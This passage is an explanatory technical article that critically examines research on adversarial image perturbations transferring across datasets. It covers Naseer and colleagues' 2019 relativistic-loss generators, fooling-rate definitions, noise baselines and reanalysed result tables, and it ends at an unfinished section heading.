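# Adversarial attacks that transfer across datasets and tasks: is there a common adversarial space?

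## What does it mean for an attack to transfer to another dataset or task?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values, scores each class on a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "goldfinch", and labels the picture with the highest-scoring class. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered on purpose to make the model get it wrong, usually in a way a person wouldn't notice. Researchers have studied these examples since 2013, and they soon found that an example made for one network often fools another with a different design, which they call transfer. Transfer matters for security because an attacker who cannot inspect a deployed system can still use their own model to make examples that may fool it.

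Most studies of transfer train both the attacker's network and the target on the same data, usually ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, instead built attacks from paintings, comics and chest X-rays, and concluded that different datasets and models have a "common adversarial space". Whether their experiments support that conclusion depends on what differed between attacker and target and on what counts as a success.

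### Budgets, surrogates and targets

The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. Its budget, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 10 allows a shift of about 4% of the range. The notation for this limit is ℓ∞ ≤ 10, where ℓ∞ is the largest change at any pixel. Budgets of 10, 12 and 16 are all common, and a bigger budget makes every attack easier, so results from papers with different budgets are harder to compare.

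In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, whose parameters they can read, then submits the altered image to the target model, whose parameters they cannot see. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) says that an attack transfers when f_t(x′) ≠ y, given that f_s(x′) ≠ y, where x′ is the altered image, y is its true label, and f_s and f_t give the labels that the surrogate and target assign. The attacker need not send the target any trial queries, which would cost money and might alert its owner.

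An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong label the attacker chose. Targeted attacks face an extra difficulty between datasets because the surrogate may not have the chosen class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have ...*, addressed this by pairing the target model's classes with related "proxy" classes in the surrogate.

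### One image, one pattern or one generator

The oldest way to build an attack starts from scratch for each image. The attacker computes which small change to the pixels would raise the surrogate's error fastest, takes a step that way, trims the total change to fit the budget, and repeats. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, February 2026), a review and benchmark, allows 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

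A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that fools a model when added to most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found such patterns by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed on an image, they added the smallest extra change that would alter its label, then shrank the sum to fit within a size limit, ε. Patterns computed from 10,000 ImageNet images at ε = 10 changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. The patterns also transferred between networks, and the one made for VGG-19 fooled each of five other architectures on more than half of the images.

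A generator sits between these two. It is a second neural network that takes an image and produces an adversarial version of it in one pass. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained generators against a fixed classifier, adjusting the generator until its outputs fooled that classifier. After training the attacker can discard the classifier, and each new image takes milliseconds. If G(x) is the raw output for image x, then Naseer and colleagues enforce the budget with

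x′ = min(x + ε, max(G(x), x − ε)),

which pulls every pixel back to within ε of its original value.

Naseer and colleagues call their generator a "universal adversarial function", which can be misleading because it computes a different perturbation for each image. Only the rule for computing the perturbation stays the same. A generator that works on unfamiliar images therefore shows that this rule transfers, not that a fixed pattern does.

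### What can differ between attacker and target

An attack can transfer across several boundaries at once, and papers do not always specify which ones. The table lists the main boundaries and defines two settings in terms of them.

| What can differ | Example | Image-shift setting | Full cross-domain setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images used to build the attack | Comics for the attacker, photographs for the target | Differ | Differ |
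| Surrogate's training data | Chest X-rays against ImageNet | Same as the target's | Differs |
| Classes | Signs of pneumonia against 1,000 everyday categories | Same | Usually differ |
| Architecture | VGG-19 against ResNet-152 | May differ | May differ |
| Task | Labelling a picture against outlining the objects in it | Same | Usually the same |

"Images used to build the attack" means the images the generator trains on. In both settings, the attacker then applies the trained generator to the kind of images the target handles, since the goal is to cause errors on those images.

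The two settings differ in the row for the surrogate's training data. In the image-shift setting, a generator may train without any photographs, but the surrogate that corrects it at every step was trained on the same photographs as the target, so the generator still gets information about the target's domain through the surrogate. In the full cross-domain setting it doesn't, because the surrogate wasn't trained on the target's data either.

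The literature uses "cross-domain" for both settings. Naseer and colleagues distinguish them in their experimental rules, calling the image-shift setting "black-box" and the full one "cross-domain black-box", but their title and abstract cover the two together. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the two experiments separately and adopts the stricter conditions, under which the attacker knows only ImageNet, has no access to the target's data, classes or model, and may not query the model. *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) likewise calls an attack cross-domain when it goes from ImageNet to datasets of birds, cars or aircraft, and cross-model when only the architecture changes. *NAT* (2025) defines the term more loosely, requiring the target's training set to differ from the generator's. Because this definition leaves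 out the surrogate, it fits either setting.

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, regard the looser usage as a mistake. They object that earlier "cross-domain" targeted attacks, in which they include the 2019 one, rely on a surrogate trained on the supposedly unknown dataset, which they call data leakage. The objection is sound for the image-shift setting, but it does not apply to the experiments that used a chest X-ray model as the surrogate and ImageNet classifiers as the targets.

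Other papers use different definitions. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020) uses "strict" only for cases where the two models have different class lists or share no training data. In *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), Huang, Erfani and colleagues call a perturbation "cross-domain" if it still works when applied to images from another dataset.

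Wang and colleagues divide transfer into three kinds. In cross-model transfer, an attack must overcome differences between the surrogate's and the target's decision boundaries and internal features. In cross-dataset transfer, the two models learned from different data distributions. Cross-domain transfer, which they consider the hardest, involves a change of task and meaning as well. These definitions don't take into account the images used to train a generator, so an attack in the image-shift setting counts only as cross-model. Yet Wang and colleagues classify the 2019 generators as cross-domain and credit them with "validating the existence of a shared adversarial space", without distinguishing between the two settings.

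### Counting successes

Suppose a target model labels 80 of 100 test images correctly. After an attack, it mislabels 52 of those 80. Of the 20 images it already mislabeled, 8 get a different wrong label, 2 get the correct label by chance, and 10 keep the same label.

The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes, whether or not the original label was right. Of the 100 images, 52 go from right to wrong, 8 from one wrong label to another, and 2 from wrong to right, so the fooling rate is 62%. Accuracy after attack is the share of images labelled correctly once they have been perturbed. Here 28 stay correct and 2 become correct, so accuracy falls from 80% to 30%. For a targeted attack, the success rate is the share of images that receive the label the attacker chose. If that label is "school bus" and 7 of the 100 images receive it, targeted success is 7%.

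Some papers use other definitions. Gu and colleagues first define the fooling rate as the share of images that the target misclassifies, which is 70% in the example. A page later, they count only the altered images that had already fooled the surrogate. If 80 of the 100 images fooled the surrogate and 60 of those also fool the target, the rate is 75%. The same attack can therefore score 62%, 70% or 75%, depending on the definition. The difference between counting changed labels and counting wrong labels shrinks as the target's clean accuracy approaches 100%, but a classifier for an unfamiliar dataset may be much less accurate than that.

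Accuracy after attack is harder to misread, provided the clean accuracy is reported with it. The models that Zhang and colleagues attacked had a clean accuracy of 96.03% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and 74.27% on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes. An accuracy of 70% after attack would therefore be a drop of about 26 points on SVHN but only about 4 on CIFAR-100. The number of queries per image also matters. The attack in *NAT* reduced average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft to 40.94% with one query per image and to 12.38% with 40.

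Even a well-defined fooling rate is hard to interpret without a noise baseline, the rate for random changes of the same size. Random changes also flip labels, because some images lie close to a decision boundary. Naseer and colleagues tested VGG-19 with Gaussian noise, which changed 23.59% of labels at ε = 10, 33.80% at ε = 16 and 61.07% at ε = 32. An attack with a fooling rate of 60% would therefore be much stronger than noise at ε = 10 but no better than noise at ε = 32.

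Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the same kind of check on another ImageNet network, CaffeNet, but held the overall length of the perturbation constant instead of the change per pixel. Random perturbations fooled the network on 10% of images, while their universal pattern fooled it on 85%. They also tried the average of all the images as a perturbation, which is a harder test than noise because it has visible structure. It also fooled the network far less often than the universal pattern did.

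Targeted attacks have their own baseline. With K classes, an attack that ignores the requested class will still hit it about once in K requests, averaged over all possible requests. That is 10% for ten classes and 0.5% for 200. Gonçalves and colleagues tested an older targeted attack, CGNC, on datasets it had not been trained for. In one run it scored 9.93% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.53% on 200 species of birds. Both scores are about what chance would give, even though the first is much higher.

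### Three versions of the common-space claim

The phrase "common adversarial space" can stand for claims of very different strength.

The weak version of the claim is that some attacks work across domains. One careful experiment would establish this if it showed that an attack built in the full cross-domain setting does clearly more damage than noise of the same size, preferably against several architectures. A result from the image-shift setting would not be enough, because there the surrogate has already learned from the target's data.

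A stronger version of the claim is that models from different domains share many adversarial directions. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space of that many dimensions and a perturbation as an arrow from that point. If the stronger version is true, the arrows that fool an X-ray model and the arrows that fool a photograph model point largely the same way. Success rates alone cannot show this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a single network has several universal perturbations nearly perpendicular to one another, so an attack could transfer between two models that share only one weakness.

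Evidence for shared directions would have to come from comparing the perturbations themselves. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this within one network, CaffeNet. They computed the smallest perturbation that changes the label for each of many images, and found that most of these perturbations lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the full space. A random perturbation drawn from the subspace's 100 leading directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for one drawn from the full space. To support the claim that directions are shared across domains, researchers would have to take the subspace from a model trained on one kind of data and find a similar advantage on a model trained on another. Two random directions in so many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so even moderate alignment would be informative.

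The strong version of the claim is that one set of perturbations fools models from any domain. Testing this requires fixing the set first, then applying it unchanged to models that were trained on unrelated data and did not start from the same pretrained network. Because the claim covers every domain, even one competent model on which the set does no better than noise would count against it. A generator's success is only indirect evidence, because the generator makes a different perturbation for each image.

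Huang and colleagues have come closest to the strong version. They optimised each universal pattern against a pool of up to 64 surrogates, all versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The patterns fooled CLIP models outside the pool on several datasets, as well as larger systems that caption pictures or answer questions about them. Huang and colleagues call this "super transferability". But the targets were all CLIP models or systems built on them, and models with so much training in common might well share a weakness that a chest X-ray classifier lacks.

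## How does the relativistic loss train an attack generator?

Naseer and colleagues attribute their generator's ability to transfer across datasets to the loss they trained it with, relativistic cross-entropy. A loss is a number that measures a network's performance, and training adjusts the network to raise or lower it. This one compares a classifier's scores for the altered image with its scores for the clean image. They argue that this comparison gives the generator a training signal that doesn't depend on the kind of image it trained on, which would help explain why an attack built from paintings works on photographs. The mathematics supports a more modest explanation, which is that relativistic cross-entropy provides a strong training signal on images the classifier still labels confidently, while ordinary cross-entropy provides almost none.

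### From image generation to attacks

Generators come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other. The generator produces images, while the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.

Poursaeed and colleagues kept the generator but replaced the discriminator with their fixed classifier. Their generator trains on a "fooling loss", which improves as the classifier's error grows. They also tried adding an ordinary GAN loss, which favours realistic images, but this worked less well. A realism test is less necessary for an attack because the budget already keeps the altered image close to the original.

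The relativistic part comes from Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*. In a standard GAN, the discriminator gives each image x a score C(x) for how real it looks. Training the generator raises the scores of generated images but doesn't lower those of real ones, so the discriminator can end up rating everything as real. Jolicoeur-Martineau considered this illogical, since half of the images it receives are generated. Her discriminator instead computes

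sigmoid(C(x_r) − C(x_f)),

where x_r is a real image, x_f is a generated one, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The result estimates how likely it is that the real image is the more realistic of the two.

Her experiments, with one run per setting, gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, the relativistic loss reduced the distance between generated and real images (lower is better) from 40.64 to 36.61 with one choice of training settings but increased it from 41.32 to 55.29 with another. The benefit was clearer on larger pictures of cats. At 128 by 128 pixels, the standard GAN got stuck in the first few steps, while a relativistic version that compares each real or generated image with the average of the other kind produced plausible cats.

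Naseer and colleagues borrowed the subtraction but applied it to a frozen classifier's scores for the same image before and after the attack. Jolicoeur-Martineau's discriminator keeps learning, and it compares a real image with an unrelated generated one. Naseer and colleagues still call their classifier a discriminator, although it scores classes such as "goldfinch" and never learns to tell altered images from clean ones. Jolicoeur-Martineau's arguments concern how a discriminator's outputs should change during training, so they are no reason to expect a benefit from a frozen one.

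### The training loop

The attacker starts with a pretrained classifier as the surrogate, a collection of images, a budget ε and a generator with random weights. The generator is a residual network that shrinks the image, processes it and enlarges it again. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of images. They need no labels, because the surrogate's top class for each clean image can serve as its label, y. A painted portrait simply gets whichever ImageNet class scores highest.
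2. Run the generator on each image x. Its output, G(x), is a whole image and may differ from x by any amount.
3. Project G(x) into the budget with the formula given earlier, then move any values below 0 or above 255 to those limits. This gives the altered image, x′.
4. Pass both x and x′ through the surrogate and record its scores.
5. Compute the loss from the two sets of scores.
6. Work backwards through the surrogate and the projection to find how each generator weight affects the loss, then adjust those weights to raise it. The surrogate's weights stay the same.

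Step 3 projects the generator's output image, whereas Poursaeed and colleagues generate a perturbation and scale all of it down until its largest value fits the budget. With ε = 10, scaling would turn changes of 50 and 5 at two pixels into 10 and 1, while projection turns them into 10 and 5 and so uses more of the budget. But with projection, a pixel of G(x) outside the permitted range contributes nothing to step 6, because a small change in its value leaves x′ the same there.

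Naseer and colleagues trained each generator for ten passes through the paintings, comics or chest X-rays. They stopped earlier for targets that had been trained on adversarial examples, because longer training weakened the attack. Their GitHub page provides generators trained against four ImageNet surrogates: VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152. The sample training command there specifies only a surrogate, a folder of images and a perturbation budget.

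### Ordinary and relativistic cross-entropy

A classifier's raw scores are called logits. Let a_k be the logit for class k on the clean image and a′_k the logit on the altered one. The classifier turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, so the probability of class y on the altered image is

p_y = exp(a′_y) / Σ_k exp(a′_k).

Ordinary cross-entropy is −log p_y, which is large when the classifier gives class y a low probability. It equals −a′_y + log Σ_k exp(a′_k). Its derivative with respect to a′_y is p_y − 1, with −1 coming from the first term and p_y from the second. The size of this gradient, 1 − p_y, determines how strongly training pushes the true-class logit down. When the classifier is nearly certain of class y, the gradient is close to zero and the loss is said to be saturated.

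Relativistic cross-entropy replaces every a′_k with a′_k − a_k:

r_y = exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σ_k exp(a′_k − a_k), and the loss is −log r_y.

The clean logits don't depend on the generator, so the same calculation gives a gradient of r_y − 1. If the altered image is almost identical to the clean one, every difference is about zero and r_y is about 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The gradient then has size 1 − 1/K, or 0.999 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, however confident the classifier is.

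Suppose a three-class classifier gives a clean input the logits (10, 2, 1), and the first class is correct. The table shows the size of the gradient on the true-class logit as an attack progresses. The last column uses the loss published by Poursaeed and colleagues, who minimise −log(H), where H is ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient has size (1 − p_y) / (−log p_y), where p_y is the probability of the true class.

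| Logits for the altered image | Top class | Ordinary cross-entropy | Relativistic cross-entropy | Poursaeed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | Correct | 0.0005 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| (8, 3, 1) | Correct | 0.008 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| (6, 4, 1) | Correct | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| (3, 6, 1) | Wrong | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

At the start, the relativistic gradient is more than a thousand times as large as the ordinary cross-entropy gradient. By the time the classifier has switched to a wrong class, the two differ by only about 5%. The relativistic loss must therefore help mainly in the early steps, where cross-entropy is saturated. The loss of Poursaeed and colleagues doesn't saturate there either, although it never uses the clean logits.

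Naseer and colleagues argue that the relativistic gradient is larger in general, but one inequality in their proof sketch fails when the clean logits are positive, as they are here. A simpler argument works if y is the classifier's top class on the clean image. Multiplying the top and bottom of r_y by exp(a_y) gives

r_y = exp(a′_y) / Σ_k exp(a′_k + a_y − a_k).

Since a_y is at least as large as every a_k, this denominator is at least as large as the one in p_y. So r_y is at most p_y, and the relativistic gradient is at least as large as the ordinary one.

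Naseer and colleagues also say that the relativistic gradient is larger when the classifier gets the clean image wrong, but this isn't always true. If the clean logits are (2, 10, 1) and the first class is still correct, the ordinary gradient starts at about 1.0 and the relativistic one at 0.67. This case doesn't arise if the attacker uses the classifier's top class as the label.

The paper's main formula subtracts the classifier's class probabilities, but its gradient analysis subtracts logits. Only subtracting logits gives the benefit described here. With probabilities, the gradient has to pass back through the softmax, and its size in the first row of the table would again be about 0.0005.

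### What a larger gradient changes

Naseer and colleagues say that larger gradients make training more efficient and the resulting attacks stronger. As evidence, they attacked 100 images on VGG-16 with MI-FGSM, which builds a separate perturbation for each image, and reported larger gradients with the relativistic loss. But MI-FGSM hardly uses the size of the gradient. At each step it divides the gradient by its total magnitude, adds the result to a running sum, and moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of that sum. Adam, which updates the generator's weights, also divides by a running estimate of gradient size. If every gradient became a thousand times larger, both methods would take almost the same steps.

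Gradient size does matter when it differs between images in the same batch, because Adam rescales only their combined gradient. Suppose a batch contains one image with logits (10, 2, 1), which the surrogate still labels confidently, and another with logits (3, 6, 1), which already fools it. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the second image's logit gradient is about 2,000 times as large as the first's, so the generator would keep improving on the image that already fools the surrogate and learn almost nothing from the other. Under the relativistic loss, the ratio is only 1.5. Reducing this imbalance more plausibly explains the loss's benefit than the overall size of its gradients does.

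Most images probably start near the top of the table, because a generator with random weights produces something like noise, which at ε = 10 leaves most labels on photographs unchanged. But ordinary cross-entropy may saturate less on paintings, since a classifier trained on photographs may be less confident about them.

Saturation also depends on the scale of the logits. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) points out that multiplying all of a classifier's logits by a constant makes it more confident without changing its decisions. If the clean logits in the example were (20, 4, 2), the ordinary gradient would shrink to about 0.0000001, while the relativistic one would still be 0.67. With even larger logits, a computer would round the ordinary gradient to zero, and rescaling could not recover it.

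### Explanations that the formula does not support

The discriminator is a frozen classifier, so its output for a clean image is the same before and after training, and the clean logits serve only as fixed offsets. Naseer and colleagues' statement that their method "forces the discriminator to maintain a high confidence scores for the clean samples" is therefore wrong.

The loss for targeted attacks has a related problem, because it amounts to ordinary cross-entropy plus a constant. It adds two cross-entropy terms, one for the altered image with the attacker's chosen class and one for the clean image with its original class. The second term doesn't depend on the generator, so it has no effect on training. Jolicoeur-Martineau makes the same observation about GANs, where researchers usually leave out such terms.

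A later comparison fits this reading. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) tested targeted generators trained against a version of VGG-19. The 2019 method succeeded on 16.26% of images against DenseNet-121, and the method of Poursaeed and colleagues succeeded on 16.19%. The two methods differed by less than 0.6 percentage points against three other networks.

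The claim that matters most for a common adversarial space is that the generator learns a "contrastive" signal, "agnostic to the underlying distribution". To see whether this follows, let θ stand for the generator's weights. The gradient that updates them is

Σ_k (r_k − [k = y]) × ∂a′_k/∂θ,

where [k = y] is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Ordinary cross-entropy has the same formula with p_k in place of r_k. The last factor, which the two losses share, describes how the surrogate's logits respond to changes in the generator. It depends on the images in the batch and on everything the surrogate learned from its own training data. The relativistic loss changes how much weight each class gets, but it leaves that dependence in place.

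The subtraction removes one kind of dependence. If the surrogate adds two points to a class's score on every painting, clean or altered, those points cancel. But photographs and chest X-rays also differ in their shapes and textures, and the surrogate's response to those doesn't cancel.

In their 2021 paper, Naseer and colleagues revised their view of their earlier loss. They wrote that generators trained with either kind of cross-entropy depend directly on how well the surrogate classifies, and that relying on class boundaries limits transfer because those boundaries vary between models.

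### Does the loss improve transfer?

The main evidence in the 2019 paper is an ablation that changes only the loss. Naseer and colleagues trained generators on paintings against ResNet-152, once with each loss, and attacked four other ImageNet networks. The relativistic loss raised the fooling rate from 79.21% to 86.95% on VGG-16, from 66.45% to 75.21% on DenseNet-121, and by about 7 and 8 points on the other two. This is good evidence that the loss helped in this case, but it covers only one surrogate and one set of images, in the image-shift setting.

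The NeurIPS 2019 reviewers accepted that the relativistic loss helped in the experiments but wanted to know why. One wrote that Naseer and colleagues "fail to explain the fundamental reason why this loss has a benefit". Another asked for more analysis of how and why it works, and noticed that the classifier had given the label "jigsaw puzzle" to every adversarial example shown. The figure numbers in that review don't match the published paper, so the researchers may have added the gradient analysis in response.

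If the relativistic loss helps because it avoids saturation, other unsaturated losses should help too. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) tested one, Relative Cross-Entropy, in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*. Despite its similar name, this loss doesn't use the clean image. It subtracts the average cross-entropy over all classes from the true-class cross-entropy. Its gradient on the true-class logit always has size 1 − 1/K, the same as the relativistic gradient at the start of an attack.

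Zhang, Benz and colleagues attacked images one at a time, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16. In a basic untargeted attack, their loss raised success rates on five other networks by only 0.4 to 2.5 points over ordinary cross-entropy. In a stronger attack, with momentum and image transformations, the two losses never differed by more than 0.6 points. Their loss did push the true class further down the ranking. Under the basic attack on DenseNet-121, the true class fell to 72nd place on average, compared with 34th for cross-entropy. The small effect on success rates fits the explanation based on imbalance within a batch, because an attack that handles each image separately and ignores the size of the gradient has no such imbalance to correct.

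The effect is much larger in targeted attacks, where ordinary cross-entropy saturates at the end instead of the start. *S⁴ST* (2024) explains that its gradient vanishes once the surrogate is confident in the attacker's chosen class. A common remedy is the logit loss, which maximises the chosen class's logit and so has a constant gradient. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) says that Zhao, Liu and Larson, who introduced this loss, reported better transfer than with cross-entropy.

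*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) offers a reason: under cross-entropy, the chosen class's lead over the others soon stops growing, and a larger lead helps the attack cross other models' decision boundaries. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) likewise reports that cross-entropy can't push the logits past a certain limit, while the logit loss can, though cross-entropy fools a model fastest and with the smallest perturbation.

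Replacing cross-entropy in the stronger attack of Zhang, Benz and colleagues raised the targeted success rate on DenseNet-121 from 38.2% to 70.2%. So saturation seems to harm targeted attacks most, and in those attacks the 2019 formula adds only a constant.

*Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) provides the broadest comparison of attack generators. Nakka and Salzmann compared the training method of Poursaeed and colleagues with the relativistic method, using the same generator architecture for both. The table shows the results for generators trained on paintings at ε = 10. Each figure is the average fooling rate over five ImageNet networks, including the surrogate when it is one of the five.

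| Surrogate | Surrogate's training data | Poursaeed and colleagues | Relativistic | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 58.3% | 70.1% | +11.8 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 73.5% | 82.6% | +9.1 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 88.2% | 87.3% | −0.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 78.1% | −0.2 |
| SqueezeNet | ImageNet | 66.4% | 66.0% | −0.4 |
| CheXNet | Chest X-rays | 68.0% | 57.5% | −10.5 |

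The relativistic method did much better with two of the five ImageNet surrogates, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and made almost no difference with the other three. The 2019 ablation also used ResNet-152. If Nakka and Salzmann kept the published loss of Poursaeed and colleagues, neither method saturates at the start, so saturation wouldn't explain these gains.

Nakka and Salzmann's results also cast doubt on another comparison in the 2019 paper. The relativistic generator trained on ImageNet had a fooling rate of 99.75% against its own surrogate, VGG-16, at ε = 10, while Poursaeed and colleagues had published a rate of 80.8% for theirs. When Nakka and Salzmann trained both generators themselves, the rates were 99.8% and 99.9%, so most of the original gap probably came from differences in set-up other than the loss.

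The relativistic method did worse in the last row of the table, the only one in the full cross-domain setting. It also did worse when Nakka and Salzmann kept the chest X-ray surrogate but trained the generators on comics or on X-rays. Averaged over all the image sets they tried with that surrogate, the older method fooled the ImageNet networks on 59.0% of images and the relativistic one on 50.0%. Attacks can therefore transfer from an X-ray model to photograph models without the relativistic loss, and in these experiments they did so more often without it.

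## What did the 2019 cross-domain experiments show?

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer and colleagues attacked only classifiers of ImageNet photographs. They varied only the images the generator trained on and, in one experiment, the data the surrogate trained on. In their abstract, they report success rates of up to about 99% at ε = 10 for generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images. Those rates come from the image-shift setting, in which the surrogate, like the targets, had trained on ImageNet. When the surrogate was a chest X-ray model, the best generator fooled 48.47% of images at the same ε.

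### The design

Each generator learned from one of four collections: about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics images, 10,000 chest X-rays or the 1.2 million ImageNet training photographs. The surrogate was either one of four ImageNet classifiers or ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 network that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Naseer and colleagues ran most tests on the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set. For comparisons that included networks hardened against attack, they used sets of 5,000 and 1,000 photographs. The main budgets were 10, 16 and 32. At 32, each pixel can change by up to about an eighth of its range.

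The collections differ in size as well as content. Ten passes through the X-rays give a generator 100,000 training images, compared with 800,000 for the paintings. A weak result for X-rays could therefore be due to shorter training as much as to the kind of image.

A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer asked how transfer depends on the combination of source and target domains. The published experiments don't show this, because the target domain never changes. For example, Naseer and colleagues did not test whether an attack built on photographs fools an X-ray model.

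### Rates near 99% with ImageNet surrogates

The table gives fooling rates at ε = 10 for two of the ImageNet surrogates. It also includes the universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for comparison. An asterisk marks an attack on the surrogate itself.

| Surrogate | Attack | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Generator, paintings | 99.58%* | 98.97% | 47.90% |
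| VGG-16 | Generator, comics | 99.83%* | 99.56% | 58.18% |
| VGG-16 | Generator, ImageNet | 99.75%* | 99.44% | 52.64% |
| VGG-16 | Universal perturbation | 78.30%* | 73.10% | 63.40% |
| ResNet-152 | Generator, paintings | 86.95% | 85.88% | 98.03%* |
| ResNet-152 | Generator, comics | 88.94% | 88.84% | 94.18%* |
| ResNet-152 | Generator, ImageNet | 95.40% | 93.26% | 99.02%* |
| ResNet-152 | Universal perturbation | 47.00% | 45.5% | 84.0%* |

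All the rates above 98% are for attacks on the surrogate itself or from VGG-16 to VGG-19, which has the same basic design with three more layers. Against ResNet-152, the generators trained on VGG-16 and those trained on VGG-19 did worse than the universal perturbation. Those trained on VGG-19 fooled ResNet-152 on 41% to 53% of images, compared with 58% for the universal perturbation. Naseer and colleagues say their attack succeeds much more often than earlier universal attacks, which is true of most of their comparisons but not of these.

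Training the generator on images from another domain did not lower its fooling rate much. The fooling rate for transfer from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 was 95.40% for the generator trained on ImageNet and 86.95% for the one trained on paintings. For transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, the generator trained on comics had a higher fooling rate than the one trained on ImageNet. The result is useful to an attacker who has a suitable surrogate but no suitable photographs. However, it is weak evidence for a space common to different datasets, because the surrogate and target networks had all learned from the same dataset.

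The paper's tables contain no result for medical images with an ImageNet surrogate. The highest fooling rate listed at ε = 10 for a generator trained on X-rays is 40.81%, far below the 99% in the abstract.

### The chest X-ray surrogate

In the full cross-domain experiment, ChexNet replaced the ImageNet surrogate. The table gives the fooling rates on the ImageNet validation set.

| Budget | Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
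|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 10 | Gaussian noise | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
| ε = 10 | Generator, paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% |
| ε = 10 | Generator, comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |
| ε = 10 | Generator, X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
| ε = 16 | Gaussian noise | 33.80% | 25.76% | 23.30% |
| ε = 16 | Generator, paintings | 66.52% | 47.51% | 44.50% |
| ε = 16 | Generator, comics | 67.75% | 51.78% | 50.37% |
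| ε = 16 | Generator, X-rays | 62.14% | 34.49% | 31.81% |
| ε = 32 | Gaussian noise | 61.07% | 47.21% | 39.90% |
| ε = 32 | Generator, paintings | 87.08% | 69.05% | 63.78% |
| ε = 32 | Generator, comics | 87.90% | 71.91% | 71.85% |
| ε = 32 | Generator, X-rays | 88.12% | 62.17% | 59.49% |

Every generator beat noise on every network, but by very different margins. At ε = 10, the paintings generator fooled VGG-19 twice as often as noise did and ResNet-50 about 1.7 times as often. The X-ray generator comes closest to a clean cross-domain test, because both it and ChexNet were trained on X-rays, although ChexNet started from ImageNet weights. It beat noise by 17 points on VGG-19 but by only about 4 points on ResNet-50 and 3.5 on DenseNet-121. With 50,000 test images, the sampling error is only about 0.2 points, so it does not explain even these small margins for this generator. Naseer and colleagues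 report one result per setting, so their results don't show how much a second training run would have changed the margins.

The margins can also be judged by how much noise would fool the model equally often. Based on interpolation between the noise rows, the X-ray generator at ε = 10 fooled ResNet-50 about as often as noise would at ε = 13. The paintings generator was equivalent to noise at about ε = 20 on ResNet-50 and ε = 24 on VGG-19.

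Naseer and colleagues point out that the attack transferred much better than noise even though X-rays have little texture, which ImageNet classifiers depend on heavily. This claim about transfer fits the VGG-19 result but overstates the other two. DenseNet-121 has the same architecture as ChexNet but was the hardest of the three networks to fool, so a shared architecture gave the attack no obvious advantage.

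Changing the surrogate lowered the fooling rate more than changing the images did. On VGG-19 at ε = 10, the rate was 93.26% with ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-152 surrogate, 85.88% with paintings and the same surrogate, and 47.12% with paintings and a ChexNet surrogate. Switching to paintings therefore lowered the rate by about 7 points, and switching to ChexNet lowered it by about 39 more. Some of the second drop may come from ChexNet's different architecture. The method may also work better than these figures show, since Nakka and Salzmann got higher rates from it with an X-ray surrogate, though on a different set of ImageNet networks.

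Naseer and colleagues write in their conclusion that generators trained on X-rays and comics fool VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 at rates of about 88% and 72%. They don't give the perturbation budget there, but the numbers match only the table rows for ε = 32, which list VGG-19 instead of VGG-16. At that budget, noise alone fooled VGG-19 on 61.07% of images and ResNet-50 on 47.21%. At ε = 10, the budget given in the paper's abstract, the same generators fooled VGG-19 on 41% to 48% of images and the other two networks on 21% to 34%.

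### Is Gaussian noise a fair baseline?

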